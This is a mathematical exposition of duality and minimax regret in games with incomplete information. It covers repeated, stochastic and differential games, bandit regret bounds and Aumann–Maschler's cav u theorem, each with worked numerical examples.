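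With several stages there is a complication. Player 2's action depends on ℓ, and ℓ is now evidence about k. The belief about k therefore differs after Left and after Right, and the future payoffs are no longer functions of the same p_a. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton solve this by moving the evidence out of the belief and into the payoffs. They multiply every payoff in state k by a weight ζ_k, the probability with which player 2 would have drawn the actions actually drawn so far if the state were k. The weights start at 1, and after action b they become

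ζ_k · Σ_ℓ Q(ℓ|k) · y_ℓ(b).

Player 2 can compute them from Q and player 2's own strategy. The recursion becomes

w_{n+1}(μ, Q, ζ) = min over y and the μ_ab of max over a of Σ_b w_n(μ_ab, Q_b, ζ_b),

where the vectors μ_ab must add up, over b, to μ_k + ζ_k · G_k(a, y) in each state k. (The formula in the paper omits the factor ζ_k on the stage payoff. It makes no difference at the first stage, where all the weights are 1, but it does after that.) If the types are independent, every ζ_k is the same, so we can divide the weights out and recover De Meyer and Marino's formula.

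For two stages of the example with the signal, at p = 1/2, player 2 starts from μ = (−7/16, −7/16) and follows the signal at the first stage: Right after signal 1, Left after signal 2. In state 1, Left then has probability 1/4, so if player 1 plays Top, G is (1/4, 0) and the vectors must add up to (−3/16, −7/16). Player 2 splits this total as follows:

| Player 2's first action | Weights ζ | New vector | Probability of Left at stage 2 |
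|---|---|---|---|
| Left (signal 2) | (1/4, 3/4) | (−3/16, −3/16) | 3/4 |
| Right (signal 1) | (3/4, 1/4) | (0, −1/4) | 0 |

After Left, for example, player 1 can still get 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. Multiplying each by its weight gives 3/16, exactly the budget. The calculation for Bottom is symmetric, so player 2 concedes at most 7/16 in either state. Player 1 can guarantee 7/16 by playing the action that can win, with probability 3/4 at the first stage and probability 1 at the second. The signal therefore reduces the value from 3/4 to 7/16.

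The concavity result extends to partially observable stochastic games, a much wider class in which the state changes and each player receives private observations of it. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, treat each player's history of actions and observations as that player's type. At every stage, the value is concave in the marginal distribution of player 1's histories if we hold the conditional distribution of player 2's histories fixed, and convex with the players' roles reversed.

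Some solvers use this shape to estimate values at distributions they have not yet examined. But the joint distribution of histories depends on both players' strategies, so a player in the middle of the game cannot compute it, although someone planning both strategies can. The theorem of Wiggers and colleagues is therefore the counterpart for these games of the concavity of v in the basic model, but it lacks the further step that gave player 2 a usable strategy there.

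### A state that changes during play

Dinah Rosenberg extended the dual game to finitely repeated stochastic games in *Duality and Markovian strategies* (1998). Li, Langbort and Shamma give an explicit recursion for one class of these games in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. In this class, only player 1 sees the current state, and the next state depends on the current one and on player 1's action.

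This creates a bookkeeping problem. At each stage, μ has one entry for each possible current state, but the next vector needs one entry for each possible next state. Let P_a(k, j) be the probability that the state moves from k to j after action a. The recursion is

w_{n+1}(μ) = min over y of max over a of min over μ′ of max over k of [ μ_k + G_k(a, y) + w_n(μ′) − Σ_j P_a(k, j) · μ′_j ].

If player 2 continues optimally from the vector μ′, player 1 can get at most w_n(μ′) − μ′_j from state j onwards. The last two terms average this bound over the next state. When the state never changes, μ′ = μ + G(a, y) is optimal and we get the old recursion. Otherwise, player 2 has to solve a further minimisation to find μ′.

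Suppose that in the two-stage example the state stays the same with probability 0.6 and switches with probability 0.4, whatever the players do. At p = 1/2 the value is 0.9. Player 1 no longer needs to hide the state at the first stage, because it only weakly predicts the state at the second. Player 2 starts from (−0.9, −0.9) and tosses a coin. After Top, the remaining budget is 0.4 if the first state was 1 and 0.9 if it was 2. Player 2 moves to the vector μ′ = (0, −1), which allows a loss of 0 if the second state is 1 and a loss of 1 if it is 2, and plays Right. If the first state was 1, the expected loss is 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.4, which is the whole budget. If it was 2, the expected loss is 0.4 · 0 + 0.6 · 1 = 0.6, which is within the budget of 0.9.

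The proof uses Sion's theorem twice. The first use swaps the order of player 2's choice of y and player 1's joint choice of state and action. The second swaps the order of player 1's choice, which comes from a compact set, and the choice of the unbounded vector μ′.

It matters that player 2's actions do not affect the state, because the distribution of the next state after player 1's action a is then the same whatever player 2 did, so one vector μ′ for each a is enough. If player 2 could also affect the hidden state, player 2's action would carry information about it, and player 2 would need a separate vector for each pair of actions.

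A changing state also makes the full linear program much larger, because player 2 must guard against every sequence of states as well as every sequence of actions. With two states, two actions for player 1 and ten stages, a changing state raises the number of payoff constraints for complete histories from 2,048 to 1,048,576.

Player 2 can influence the state if both players see it and it reveals nothing about player 1's type. Chen, Guo and Liao (2021), in *Discounted semi-Markov games with incomplete information on one side*, study games with a fixed hidden type, a public state that both players influence, and random times between decisions. In these games, player 2 needs the vector and the current public state.

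In such a game, the players could make infinitely many decisions in a finite time, so discounting would not make the later decisions negligible. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for some positive δ and ε, each wait lasts longer than δ with probability at least ε. With a discount rate of 1, the expected discount factor after n decisions is at most (1 − ε + ε · e^(−δ))^n. For δ = 1 and ε = 1/2, this is about 2% after ten decisions.

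In each of these models, player 2 can update everything the strategy needs without knowing player 1's strategy:

| Game | What player 2 keeps track of |
|---|---|
| Fixed state, only player 1 informed | μ |
| Independent types on both sides | μ and the belief about ℓ |
| Correlated types | μ, the conditional probabilities Q and the weights ζ |
| Hidden state moved by player 1 | μ, with one entry for each possible current state |
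| Fixed hidden type, public state | μ and the public state |

In games with a fixed number of stages, player 2 also needs to know how many are left.

### Differential games and Isaacs's condition

In a differential game, both players continuously steer a position x(t), a list of real numbers. Player 1 chooses a control u(t), player 2 chooses a control v(t), and the position changes at the rate

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t)).

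At a final time T, player 1 receives g(x(T)) from player 2. The standard example is a pursuit, where the payoff is the distance between the players at time T.

Isaacs's condition, named after Rufus Isaacs, requires that for every position x and every direction ξ,

max over u of [ min over v of f(x, u, v) · ξ ] = min over v of [ max over u of f(x, u, v) · ξ ].

The condition means that if the players competed for an instant over how fast the position moves in the direction ξ, it would not matter who committed first. We write H(x, ξ) for the common value of the two sides. The condition holds if f is the sum of a term that depends on u and a term that depends on v, because each player's best control then doesn't depend on the other's. It fails if each player has an on-off control and the position moves at speed 1 when the controls match and stays still when they differ. For ξ = 1, the left side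 is then 0 and the right side is 1.

Rida Laraki turned the dual of a repeated game into a differential game in *Repeated games with lack of information on one side* (2002). With average payoffs, the path of the vector μ becomes smooth as the number of stages grows. In the limit, μ is the position, G(a, y) is its velocity, and the final payoff is the largest entry of μ. If player 1 can also mix actions, the velocity is linear in each player's mixed action, so von Neumann's theorem gives Isaacs's condition. Laraki found the limit of the stage games' values by solving the differential game, whereas people usually approximate differential games by games in stages.

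In the two-state example with total time 1, the dual value with time s left is the maximum over p of s · p(1 − p) + p·μ. Here p(1 − p) is the value of a single stage when neither player knows the state. Player 2 plays Left with probability

1/2 − (μ_1 − μ_2)/(2s),

or with probability 0 or 1 if this number falls outside that range. Starting from μ = (0, 0), if player 1 plays Top throughout, μ_1 climbs to 1/4 by time 3/4. Player 2 then plays only Right, so μ_1 stays at 1/4, which is also the dual value at the start.

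### How duality proves that a value exists

Laraki's differential game has no hidden information, since both players can see μ. In *Differential games with asymmetric information*, Cardaliaguet (2006) studies games where the players steer a position and each has a private type. Chance draws the types k and ℓ independently, one player learns k and the other learns ℓ, and the final payoff is g_kℓ(x(T)). The players see each other's controls and can react after a short delay. The delay ensures that any pair of strategies produces a single course of play. The players can also randomise, which they need to do to hide their types.

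The earlier proofs that a value exists do not carry over directly to continuous time. There are infinitely many strategies, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply. Sion's theorem requires a compact set of strategies, but strategies with shorter and shorter delays may converge to one with no delay, which the rules do not allow.

For differential games without private information, the usual proof uses an equation. Under Isaacs's condition, the max-min value V⁻ and the min-max value V⁺ both satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

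V_t + H(x, DV) = 0,

where V_t is the rate of change of V in time and DV is its slope in x. They also agree at time T. Since the equation has only one solution with given final values, V⁻ = V⁺.

This proof fails when a player has private information. Suppose player 2 does nothing, and player 1 moves a point along a line at any velocity between −1 and 1, receiving its final position in state 1 and minus its final position in state 2. Player 1 should go right at full speed in state 1 and left at full speed in state 2. With time s left and the point at x, the value is s + (2p − 1) · x. Its time derivative is −1 and its slope in x is 2p − 1, so the left side of the equation is −1 + |2p − 1|, which is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The equation holds p constant, so it describes a player who doesn't use the private information. Cardaliaguet (2006), in *Representations formulas for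 differential games with asymmetric information*, computes the values of several other games.

The dual value does better. In the dual game, player 1 picks the state and then moves, so

w = s + max(μ_1 + x, μ_2 − x).

Away from the kink where the two terms are equal, the slope of w in x is 1 or −1, and the equation holds because −1 + 1 = 0. With private information on both sides, the dual values need not solve the equation exactly, but Cardaliaguet shows that they satisfy inequalities, and these are enough.

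Cardaliaguet lets player 1 minimise, but if player 1 maximises instead, the proof starts by showing that V⁻ and V⁺ are concave in p and convex in q. For V⁺, concavity in p follows as in the repeated game. To prove convexity in q, suppose q = λ · q′ + (1 − λ) · q″. Player 2 can take a nearly optimal strategy for q′ and another for q″, and use the first with probability λ · q′_ℓ/q_ℓ when the type is ℓ. Player 2 then uses the first strategy with overall probability λ and the second with probability 1 − λ, and the type has distribution q′ given the first and q″ given the second. Player 2 therefore concedes at most the average of the two values with weights λ and 1 − λ, up to a small error.

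Now take the conjugate of V⁺ in p:

w⁺(t, x, μ, q) = max over p of [ V⁺(t, x, p, q) + p·μ ].

For a short time h, player 2 could ignore ℓ and simply steer the position to make w⁺ small at time t + h. Player 2 could then switch to a nearly optimal strategy for the position reached. (A finite list of such strategies is enough, since a strategy that is nearly optimal at one position is nearly optimal at all positions close to it.) Since this is only one of player 2's options, w⁺ now is at most what player 2 can achieve this way:

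w⁺(t, x, μ, q) ≤ inf over τ of [ sup over σ of w⁺(t + h, x(t + h), μ, q) ].

This is the continuous version of the bound for a player 2 who hides ℓ for one stage. The vector μ does not change, because the players receive nothing before time T. Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

w⁺_t + H(x, Dw⁺) ≥ 0.

The same argument for player 1 uses the conjugate of V⁻ in q,

w⁻(t, x, p, ν) = min over q of [ V⁻(t, x, p, q) + q·ν ],

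and gives w⁻_t + H(x, Dw⁻) ≤ 0. Both functions can have kinks, where they have no slope. There the inequalities hold in the viscosity sense, which means that we test them on smooth functions that touch w⁺ from above or w⁻ from below. The first inequality comes with the minimum over v outside the maximum over u, and the second with the order reversed. Isaacs's condition is what allows us to use the same H in both.

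We cannot compare w⁺ and w⁻ directly, because one depends on (μ, q) and the other on (p, ν). Cardaliaguet therefore proved a new comparison theorem. Suppose that V⁺ exceeds V⁻ somewhere. For a small σ > 0 and for ε > 0, choose two times and positions, (s, y) and (t, x), and priors p and q to maximise

V⁺(s, y, p, q) − V⁻(t, x, p, q) − |(s, y) − (t, x)|²/ε − σ · (T − t).

At the maximum, some linear function of p touches both V⁺ and V⁻ from above, up to a constant, and some linear function of q touches both from below. These supply the μ and ν at which to use the inequalities for w⁺ and w⁻. With ξ = 2(y − x)/ε, subtracting one inequality from the other leaves

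H(x, ξ) − H(y, ξ) ≤ −σ.

As ε goes to zero, x and y approach each other fast enough for the left side to vanish, but the right side stays at −σ. This is a contradiction, so V⁺ ≤ V⁻. Since V⁻ never exceeds V⁺, the two are equal and the game has a value.

In finite games, we knew from von Neumann's theorem that a value existed and used duality to find player 2's strategy. Here we use duality to prove that the value exists. Cardaliaguet's theorem is for games that end at a fixed time T, so it does not contradict the fact that some infinitely repeated games have no value.

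### Correlated types, hidden positions and noise

Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information*, extends the theorem to correlated types by taking the conjugate in p with Q held fixed. The proof does not need the weights ζ. The inequality for w⁺ comes from having player 2 ignore ℓ for a short time. Player 2's actions then reveal nothing about ℓ, so Q and the weights do not change.

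The types can also affect the starting position, how the position moves and the payoffs received along the way. Both players see all the controls, so both can compute where the position would be under every pair (k, ℓ). Oliu-Barton combines these possible positions and the payoffs accumulated under each pair into one larger position. Isaacs's condition must then hold for the larger position.

This can be a much stronger requirement, because the same controls move all the possible positions at once. In the two-state example with pure actions, the order of commitment does not matter in either payoff table alone, but it matters in their average at p = 1/2. *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (Wu, 2025) studies a game in which neither player knows the starting position, and therefore assumes that the condition holds after averaging over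 any belief about the position.

Random noise in the motion makes the proof harder. *Stochastic differential games with asymmetric information* follows the same plan, but the equation contains second derivatives, Isaacs's condition has to include the noise term, and the comparison theorem needs a new maximum principle. *Pathwise Strategies for Stochastic Differential Games* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2013) includes an erratum with a new definition of a strategy that gives a correct meaning to one of the original statements.

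None of these existence proofs gives the players optimal strategies. The inequality for w⁺ covers only strategies in which player 2 ignores ℓ for a while, but an optimal strategy may need to use ℓ at once. For repeated games, De Meyer and Marino's recursion holds with equality, so player 2 can use it to find the next move. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton listed finding such an equation for differential games as an open problem.

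## Minimax regret and the least favourable prior

So far, player 2 has known the prior but not the state. Statisticians and designers of learning algorithms often know neither. They can still measure a strategy's regret in each state, which is its shortfall from what someone who knew the state could achieve. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any strategy can achieve. By a duality theorem, it equals the lowest average regret achievable under a given prior, maximised over all priors.

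### Decisions against Nature

Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of 1950 deals with rules that someone chooses before seeing the data. A drug regulator, for example, might decide in advance which trial results would lead to approval. Let R_k(τ) be the regret of rule τ in state k. Given a prior p, the Bayesian regret of τ is the average Σ_k p_k · R_k(τ).

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe the usual way to find a rule with the smallest worst-case regret. One imagines a zero-sum game in which an opponent called Nature picks the prior to make the Bayesian regret large. In an equilibrium of this game, the rule is minimax and Nature's choice is a least favourable prior. The theorem states that

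min over τ of [ max over k of R_k(τ) ] = max over p of [ min over τ of Σ_k p_k · R_k(τ) ].

The max-min on the right can never exceed the min-max on the left, so only the other direction needs a minimax theorem.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that when the criterion is the payoff itself, Nature can choose an environment where every reward is zero. All policies do equally badly there, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer one. Every policy also has zero regret there, so Nature gains nothing by choosing such an environment when the criterion is regret.

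In the one-stage, two-state example, player 2's regret equals the payoff, because an informed player 2 would concede 0. As we found from the linear program, choosing between Left and Right with a fair coin limits the regret to 1/2 in either state, and the least favourable prior is (1/2, 1/2). Left and Right are both optimal against this prior, yet each has a worst-case regret of 1. So an optimal reply to the least favourable prior is not necessarily a minimax strategy.

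### Lattimore and Szepesvári's theorem

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of m actions and sees only the loss from the chosen action. Partial monitoring is a more general problem in which, after each action, the learner sees a signal that need not reveal the loss. An adversary secretly fixes the outcomes x = (x_1, …, x_n) of all n rounds in advance. The regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single action for that sequence.

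The learner corresponds to player 2 and the whole sequence x to the state, which player 1 chooses. Player 1 does nothing else. The benchmark is the best single action, which is weaker than full information because someone who knew x could change actions from round to round. For example, if two actions alternate between losses of 0 and 1 over 100 rounds, with one losing 0 whenever the other loses 1, the best single action loses 50 and the best sequence of actions loses 0.

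In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) prove the equality for any sets of outcomes and signals, as long as there are finitely many actions. They start by replacing policies that randomise in each round with mixtures of deterministic policies, in the spirit of Kuhn's theorem. A deterministic policy assigns one of the m actions to each possible sequence of signals.

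The list may be infinitely long, but each entry has only finitely many possible values. Any product of compact sets is compact (Tychonoff's theorem), so the set of all lists is compact. The mixtures, which are probability distributions over these lists, therefore form a compact convex set.

For a fixed sequence x, the regret is continuous in the policy. The first entry of the list determines the first action, which determines the first signal, which determines which entry applies next. Only finitely many entries can matter against x, so two policies that agree on those entries have the same regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári consider only priors that put weight on finitely many sequences, so the Bayesian regret is a finite weighted sum and they don't need to show that the regret can be integrated over an infinite set of sequences.

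The Bayesian regret is linear in the mixture and linear in the prior, and one of the two sets is compact, so Sion's theorem gives

min over mixtures of [ sup over priors ] = sup over priors of [ min over mixtures ].

On the left side, Nature can put all the weight on the worst sequence, so the supremum over priors is the worst-case regret. On the right side, the prior is fixed and a mixture's regret is the average of the regrets of its deterministic policies, so at least one of those policies does as well as the mixture. Backward induction shows that randomising in each round does not help either. The right side is therefore the largest Bayesian regret, over all priors, of a learner who replies optimally to the prior. The best mixture on the left can be rewritten as a policy that randomises in each round.

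The learner may need to randomise on the left, but never on the right, where the prior is known. A best policy exists because the set of mixtures is compact. The set of priors is not compact, so there may be no least favourable prior, only a sequence of priors whose Bayesian regret approaches the supremum.

### What the reinforcement-learning versions assume

In reinforcement learning, unlike in partial monitoring, the learner's actions affect later outcomes. The standard model is a Markov decision process, a system that moves between conditions with probabilities that depend on its current condition and the learner's action. (These conditions are usually called "states", but here the state is the hidden fact of which process the learner faces.) The benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows the process.

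Kleine Buening and colleagues assume finitely many processes, states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed finite horizon. This leaves finitely many deterministic policies, so the game against Nature has a finite payoff matrix and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies.

In *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) allow continuous conditions and actions. They index the processes by a parameter from a compact set, and assume that the regret is bounded and, for each policy, continuous in the parameter. The set of priors is then compact, so the set of policies doesn't have to be. If the conditions, actions and parameters are all finite, bounded regret is enough, and the rewards may be random.

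| Theorem | Compact set | Main conditions | What must exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Szepesvári | Policies | Finitely many actions | A best policy |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Both | Finitely many processes, conditions and actions; known rewards | A best policy and a least favourable prior |
| Bongole and colleagues | Priors | Compact parameter set; bounded, continuous regret | A least favourable prior |

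The equality can fail if the benchmark knows only the prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that there is always a gap if two of the processes have no optimal policy in common. Our one-stage example behaves the same way. Someone who knows p but not the state concedes min(p, 1 − p). If player 2 plays Left with probability y, the regret against that benchmark is

p·y + (1 − p)·(1 − y) − min(p, 1 − p).

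If Nature picks p first, player 2 can copy the benchmark and have no regret. If player 2 picks y first, Nature can make certain whichever state is worse for player 2, so the regret is the larger of y and 1 − y, which is at least 1/2. Subtracting the concave function min(p, 1 − p) makes the regret convex in p, but Sion's theorem requires it to be quasi-concave in p because Nature maximises.

### Bounding regret without constructing a policy

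Suppose that for every prior there is a policy, possibly a different one each time, with Bayesian regret at most B. By the theorem, the minimax regret is then at most B, so under Lattimore and Szepesvári's conditions a single policy keeps the regret at or below B against every sequence, although the argument does not identify that policy.

They apply this to bandits using Thompson sampling, in which the learner plays each action with the current probability that it is the best one in hindsight. Let P_t(a) be this probability for action a in round t, and let

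F(P) = −2 · Σ_a √P(a).

This function is convex and always lies between −2√m and −2. As the learner gathers evidence, the expected value of F(P_t) can only rise, and its total rise is less than 2√m. Let g_t be the expected rise in round t. The main step is to show that the expected regret in that round is at most √(√m · g_t), so the learner can have a large regret only in rounds that also provide a lot of information about which action is best. Adding up the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total of at most

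√(n · √m · Σ_t g_t) ≤ √(n · √m · 2√m) = √(2mn).

This holds for every prior, so √(2mn) also bounds the minimax regret. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, some policy loses at most about 447 more than the best single action. The previous best bound, √(8mn), allowed about 894, but an explicit algorithm achieved it. *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio* (Zimmert and Lattimore, 2019) later gave an efficient algorithm whose regret matches the new bound up to lower-order terms.

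Thompson sampling fails on some partial monitoring problems. It never plays an action that cannot be the best, even if that action is the only way to get useful information, and its regret can then grow in proportion to n. Lattimore and Szepesvári therefore design a different sampling rule for those problems. The duality argument is unchanged because it works with any policy that has a good Bayesian regret bound.

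Kleine Buening and colleagues develop reinforcement learning algorithms that search for approximately minimax policies within particular classes, such as policies that sample from the posterior. They report that these policies are more robust than ones built on a uniform prior.

### Minimax regret as a dual game

The dual game gives the same equality directly when there are finitely many states. Let V_k be the value of the game in state k when both players know the state. The most that player 1 can get against τ in that state is β_k(τ), so player 2's regret is R_k(τ) = β_k(τ) − V_k. Now set μ_k = −V_k. The two expressions for the dual value become

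w(−V) = min over τ of [ max over k of (β_k(τ) − V_k) ] = max over p of [ v(p) − Σ_k p_k · V_k ].

The first expression is the minimax regret. The sum in the second is the average amount player 2 would concede if both players learned the state before play. The difference is therefore the most player 2 would give up to have the state announced, and a least favourable prior maximises this amount.

Geometrically, V_k is the height of v at the corner where state k is certain, and Σ_k p_k · V_k is the height at p of the flat surface through the corner points of v's graph. Since v is concave, it lies on or above this surface. The minimax regret is the largest vertical distance between the two.

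In the two-state example, V = (0, 0) and v(p) = min(p, 1 − p), so the distance is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. This agrees with the linear program. With two stages, the same formula gives v_2(1/2) = 3/4.

Lattimore and Szepesvári's regret corresponds to a different vector, whose entry for each sequence x is minus the total loss of the best single action. If there were finitely many sequences, their theorem would follow from the identity for w, which holds for any vector μ. They need the extra work in their proof to handle infinite sets of outcomes and signals.

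The bound for player 2's strategies in the dual game also carries over. If τ⁺ minimises the worst-case regret, then for every prior p

p·β(τ⁺) ≤ Σ_k p_k · V_k + w(−V).

Player 2 therefore concedes at most the full-information average plus the minimax regret, even without knowing which prior is correct. If the prior is least favourable, τ⁺ is also a security strategy in the primal game.

During play, μ_k now records the regret accumulated in state k. In the two-stage example, the vector μ starts at (0, 0) instead of (−3/4, −3/4), which leads to the same play as before. A player who forgot the first stage and minimised regret from scratch would toss another coin and could end up with a regret of 1 in state 1.

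### Whether the least favourable prior is a belief

The least favourable prior consists of the multipliers on the constraints that cap the regret in each state. It can therefore change when the problem changes, even if no state has become more or less likely.

Adding 2 to every payoff in state 1 of the one-stage example does not change the regrets, so the least favourable prior for regret is still (1/2, 1/2). But for the payoff itself, state 1 is now the worst case, so the least favourable prior puts probability 1 on it.

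The horizon matters too. Suppose that instead we triple the payoffs in state 1. The full-information values are still 0, and the values of the one-stage and two-stage games are

v_1(p) = min(3p, 1 − p) and v_2(p) = min(6p, (1 + 5p)/2, (2 + p)/2, 2 − 2p).

The first is largest at p = 1/4 and the second at p = 2/5. If these values of p were beliefs, player 2 would have to consider state 1 more likely just because the game had a second stage.

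Kleine Buening and colleagues ask which prior an agent without domain knowledge should adopt, and consider the worst-case prior as a candidate. Lim and Park object to treating this prior as a description of anyone's beliefs. A minimax rule is optimal against the least favourable prior, and it remains optimal after the data arrive if one updates that prior by Bayes's rule. But the updated prior may be one that no reasonable person would hold after seeing the data.

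The main example comes from Jörg Stoye's work on treatment choice and compares two treatments. A fair coin flip determines which treatment each patient gets, and the patient either recovers (a success) or does not (a failure). The minimax-regret rule picks treatment 1 if the successes of treatment 1 plus the failures of treatment 0 outnumber the failures of treatment 1 plus the successes of treatment 0.

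Now suppose 99 of 100 patients recover with treatment 1, and 550 of 1,000 with treatment 0. The count for treatment 1 is 99 + 450 = 549 and the count for treatment 0 is 1 + 550 = 551, so the rule picks treatment 0. Yet the estimated advantage of treatment 1 is 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.

The least favourable prior explains this odd choice. Regret is the difference between the treatments' success rates multiplied by the chance of picking the worse treatment. A large difference is easy to detect and a tiny one causes little regret, so Nature does best with an intermediate difference. Lim and Park prove that, for 1,100 patients, every least favourable prior puts the difference at about 2.3 percentage points in one direction or the other. Under such a prior, the data can be evidence of which treatment is slightly better, but not of a 44-point difference.

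This example is less damaging than it looks, because a split of 1,000 to 100 in 1,100 fair coin tosses is about 27 standard deviations from the expected one. Such data are so improbable that a rule can handle them badly with almost no increase in its expected regret. However, Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 observations show that, under more ordinary splits, the rule also withholds treatments that pass a conventional significance test, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

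They also find such cases in a real experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The treatment corrected the men's beliefs about how many other men support women working outside the home, and the outcome was whether they signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 treated men signed up, against 1 of 16 untreated men. A one-sided test favours the treatment (p = 0.041), but the minimax counts are 22 for the treatment and 24 against, so the minimax rule withholds it. The same conflict occurs in 18 subgroups, 2 of them at the 5% level and 16 only at the 10% level. Since the subgroups come from combinations of twelve characteristics, some would pass these tests by chance.

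Lim and Park instead propose criteria that evaluate actions after the data arrive, for example by their worst-case regret over a confidence interval. In the treatment problem, this means choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate. The decision maker then has no reason to abandon the rule later, but the rule does not achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret over all states. Which rule is better depends on whether the decision maker can commit to one in advance.

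### An experiment with adversarial teams

A team that has some information about the state may not want to prepare for every prior. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies capture-the-flag on a graph, where three Blue agents look for a flag that two Red agents defend. Red knows which of three places holds the flag, but Blue has only a nominal prior of 0.10 for Left, 0.35 for Right and 0.55 for Middle. Blue scores 1 for a capture and −1 if time runs out.

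Their method minimises Blue's worst-case expected regret over priors that give Left a probability of at most 0.15. The other two probabilities have no further restrictions. They compare it with three other ways to train Blue: on the nominal prior alone, for worst-case regret over all priors, and for worst-case payoff over the same restricted priors.

Aggarwal and How measure regret against Blue's best reply to a given Red strategy, whereas dual-game regret uses the full-information value V_k as its benchmark. Their benchmark therefore changes with Red's strategy, so Blue's regret and Red's payoff no longer form a zero-sum game. They prove with a fixed-point theorem that an equilibrium exists, but the program they use to look for one is only an approximation. If the benchmark were V_k, the problem for a finite game would be a linear program.

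The experiment tests Blue's replies to fixed Red strategies, not full equilibria. Each of 24 blocks contains 12 training runs, one for each combination of three Red strategies and four Blue methods. All runs in a block start from the same neural network and random seed. The table gives the difference in worst-case regret over the restricted priors, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative difference means the restricted-regret method had lower worst-case regret.

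| How Red's strategy was computed | Against nominal training | Against regret over all priors | Against worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal prior | −0.183 (−0.325 to −0.039) | −0.628 (−0.701 to −0.552) | 0.013 (−0.033 to 0.057) |
| Regret over all priors | −0.146 (−0.288 to −0.005) | −0.039 (−0.093 to 0.013) | 0.033 (−0.012 to 0.078) |
| Regret over restricted priors | −0.155 (−0.276 to −0.038) | −0.059 (−0.114 to −0.004) | 0.005 (−0.036 to 0.046) |

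The restricted-regret method beats nominal training against all three Red strategies. It does no better than the payoff method with the same set of priors, so on this map the gain seems to come from preparing for several priors, not from using regret.

Training for regret over all priors can leave Blue with high regret over the restricted priors. In one block, Nature's prior put most of its weight on Left for 13 of the 14 training phases, although Left's nominal probability was only 0.10. Blue's final worst-case regret over the restricted priors was 1.154, compared with 0.332 for the restricted-regret method.

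Aggarwal and How then designed a second map to separate regret from payoff. They made the Middle flag hard to capture, even for a team that knew where it was, and the Right flag easy. Blue has little regret when it fails at Middle, because an informed team would probably fail too. The least favourable prior for regret gave Right a probability of 0.85, while the one for payoff gave Middle 0.85. Against the Red strategy for the nominal prior, the regret method's worst-case regret was 0.065 lower than the payoff method's (interval 0.013 to 0.115), while the payoff method's worst-case score was 0.044 higher. Every run on the first map started from a copy of the same scripted Blue strategy, and Aggarwal and How note that this may have influenced the comparison with regret over all priors.

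## Repeated games solved exactly

Aumann and Maschler worked out how much of their private information player 1 should use when the game has many stages and the players care about the average payoff, v_n(p)/n. The answer depends on a single function of the prior, a function you can calculate by hand in small games.

### The non-revealing game

Suppose player 1 plays the same mixed action in every state. Player 2 then learns nothing about the state, and each stage is an ordinary matrix game with the expected payoffs Σ_k p_k · M_k(a, b) as its entries. This is the non-revealing game, and u(p) is its value.

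In the two-state example, the table has p at (Top, Left), 1 − p at (Bottom, Right), and 0 elsewhere. If player 1 plays Top with probability 1 − p, the expected payoff is p(1 − p) against either column. Player 2 can hold the payoff to this amount by playing Left with probability 1 − p. So u(p) = p(1 − p).

The concavification of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. With two states, its graph is a string pulled tight over the graph of u. Aumann and Maschler's theorem is that

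v_n(p)/n → cav u(p) as n grows.

They also proved the stronger result that, for any margin ε, each player has a single strategy that comes within ε of cav u(p) in every sufficiently long game, so neither player has to know the length in advance.

In the example, u is concave, so cav u = u and the long-run value at p = 1/2 is 1/4. Player 1 should toss a fair coin at every stage and never use the information.

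Renault also gives a game at the other extreme, where player 1 loses 1 if the players choose Bottom and Right in state 1, or Top and Left in state 2, and all other payoffs are 0. Here u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex, and cav u is 0 everywhere. Player 1 gets 0 by always playing Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. This reveals the state to player 2 at once, but player 2 cannot use it to make player 1 lose.

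### Splitting the prior

Player 1 can guarantee cav u(p) by controlling what player 2 learns. Suppose player 1 wants player 2's belief to become q^s with probability c_s, where s runs over a finite list of messages. The beliefs must average to the prior, Σ_s c_s · q^s = p. In state k, player 1 then draws message s with probability

c_s · q^s_k / p_k.

By Bayes's rule, the probability of state k given s is exactly q^s_k. This is the splitting lemma.

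After drawing s, player 1 plays an optimal action of the non-revealing game at q^s in every stage. Each stage's expected payoff is at least u(q^s), even if player 2 learns s, so player 1 guarantees an average of Σ_s c_s · u(q^s). The largest such average over all splittings of p is cav u(p), and player 1 never needs more messages than there are states to achieve it. So v_n(p)/n ≥ cav u(p) for every n.

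In another of Renault's games, player 1 should reveal part of the information. Player 2 has three actions:

| | State 1: Left | Middle | Right | State 2: Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In the non-revealing game, Left yields 4p, Middle yields 4(1 − p), and player 1 can get |4p − 2| against Right. The value u(p) is the smallest of these three numbers. Its graph is M-shaped, with peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 and a dip to 0 at p = 1/2.

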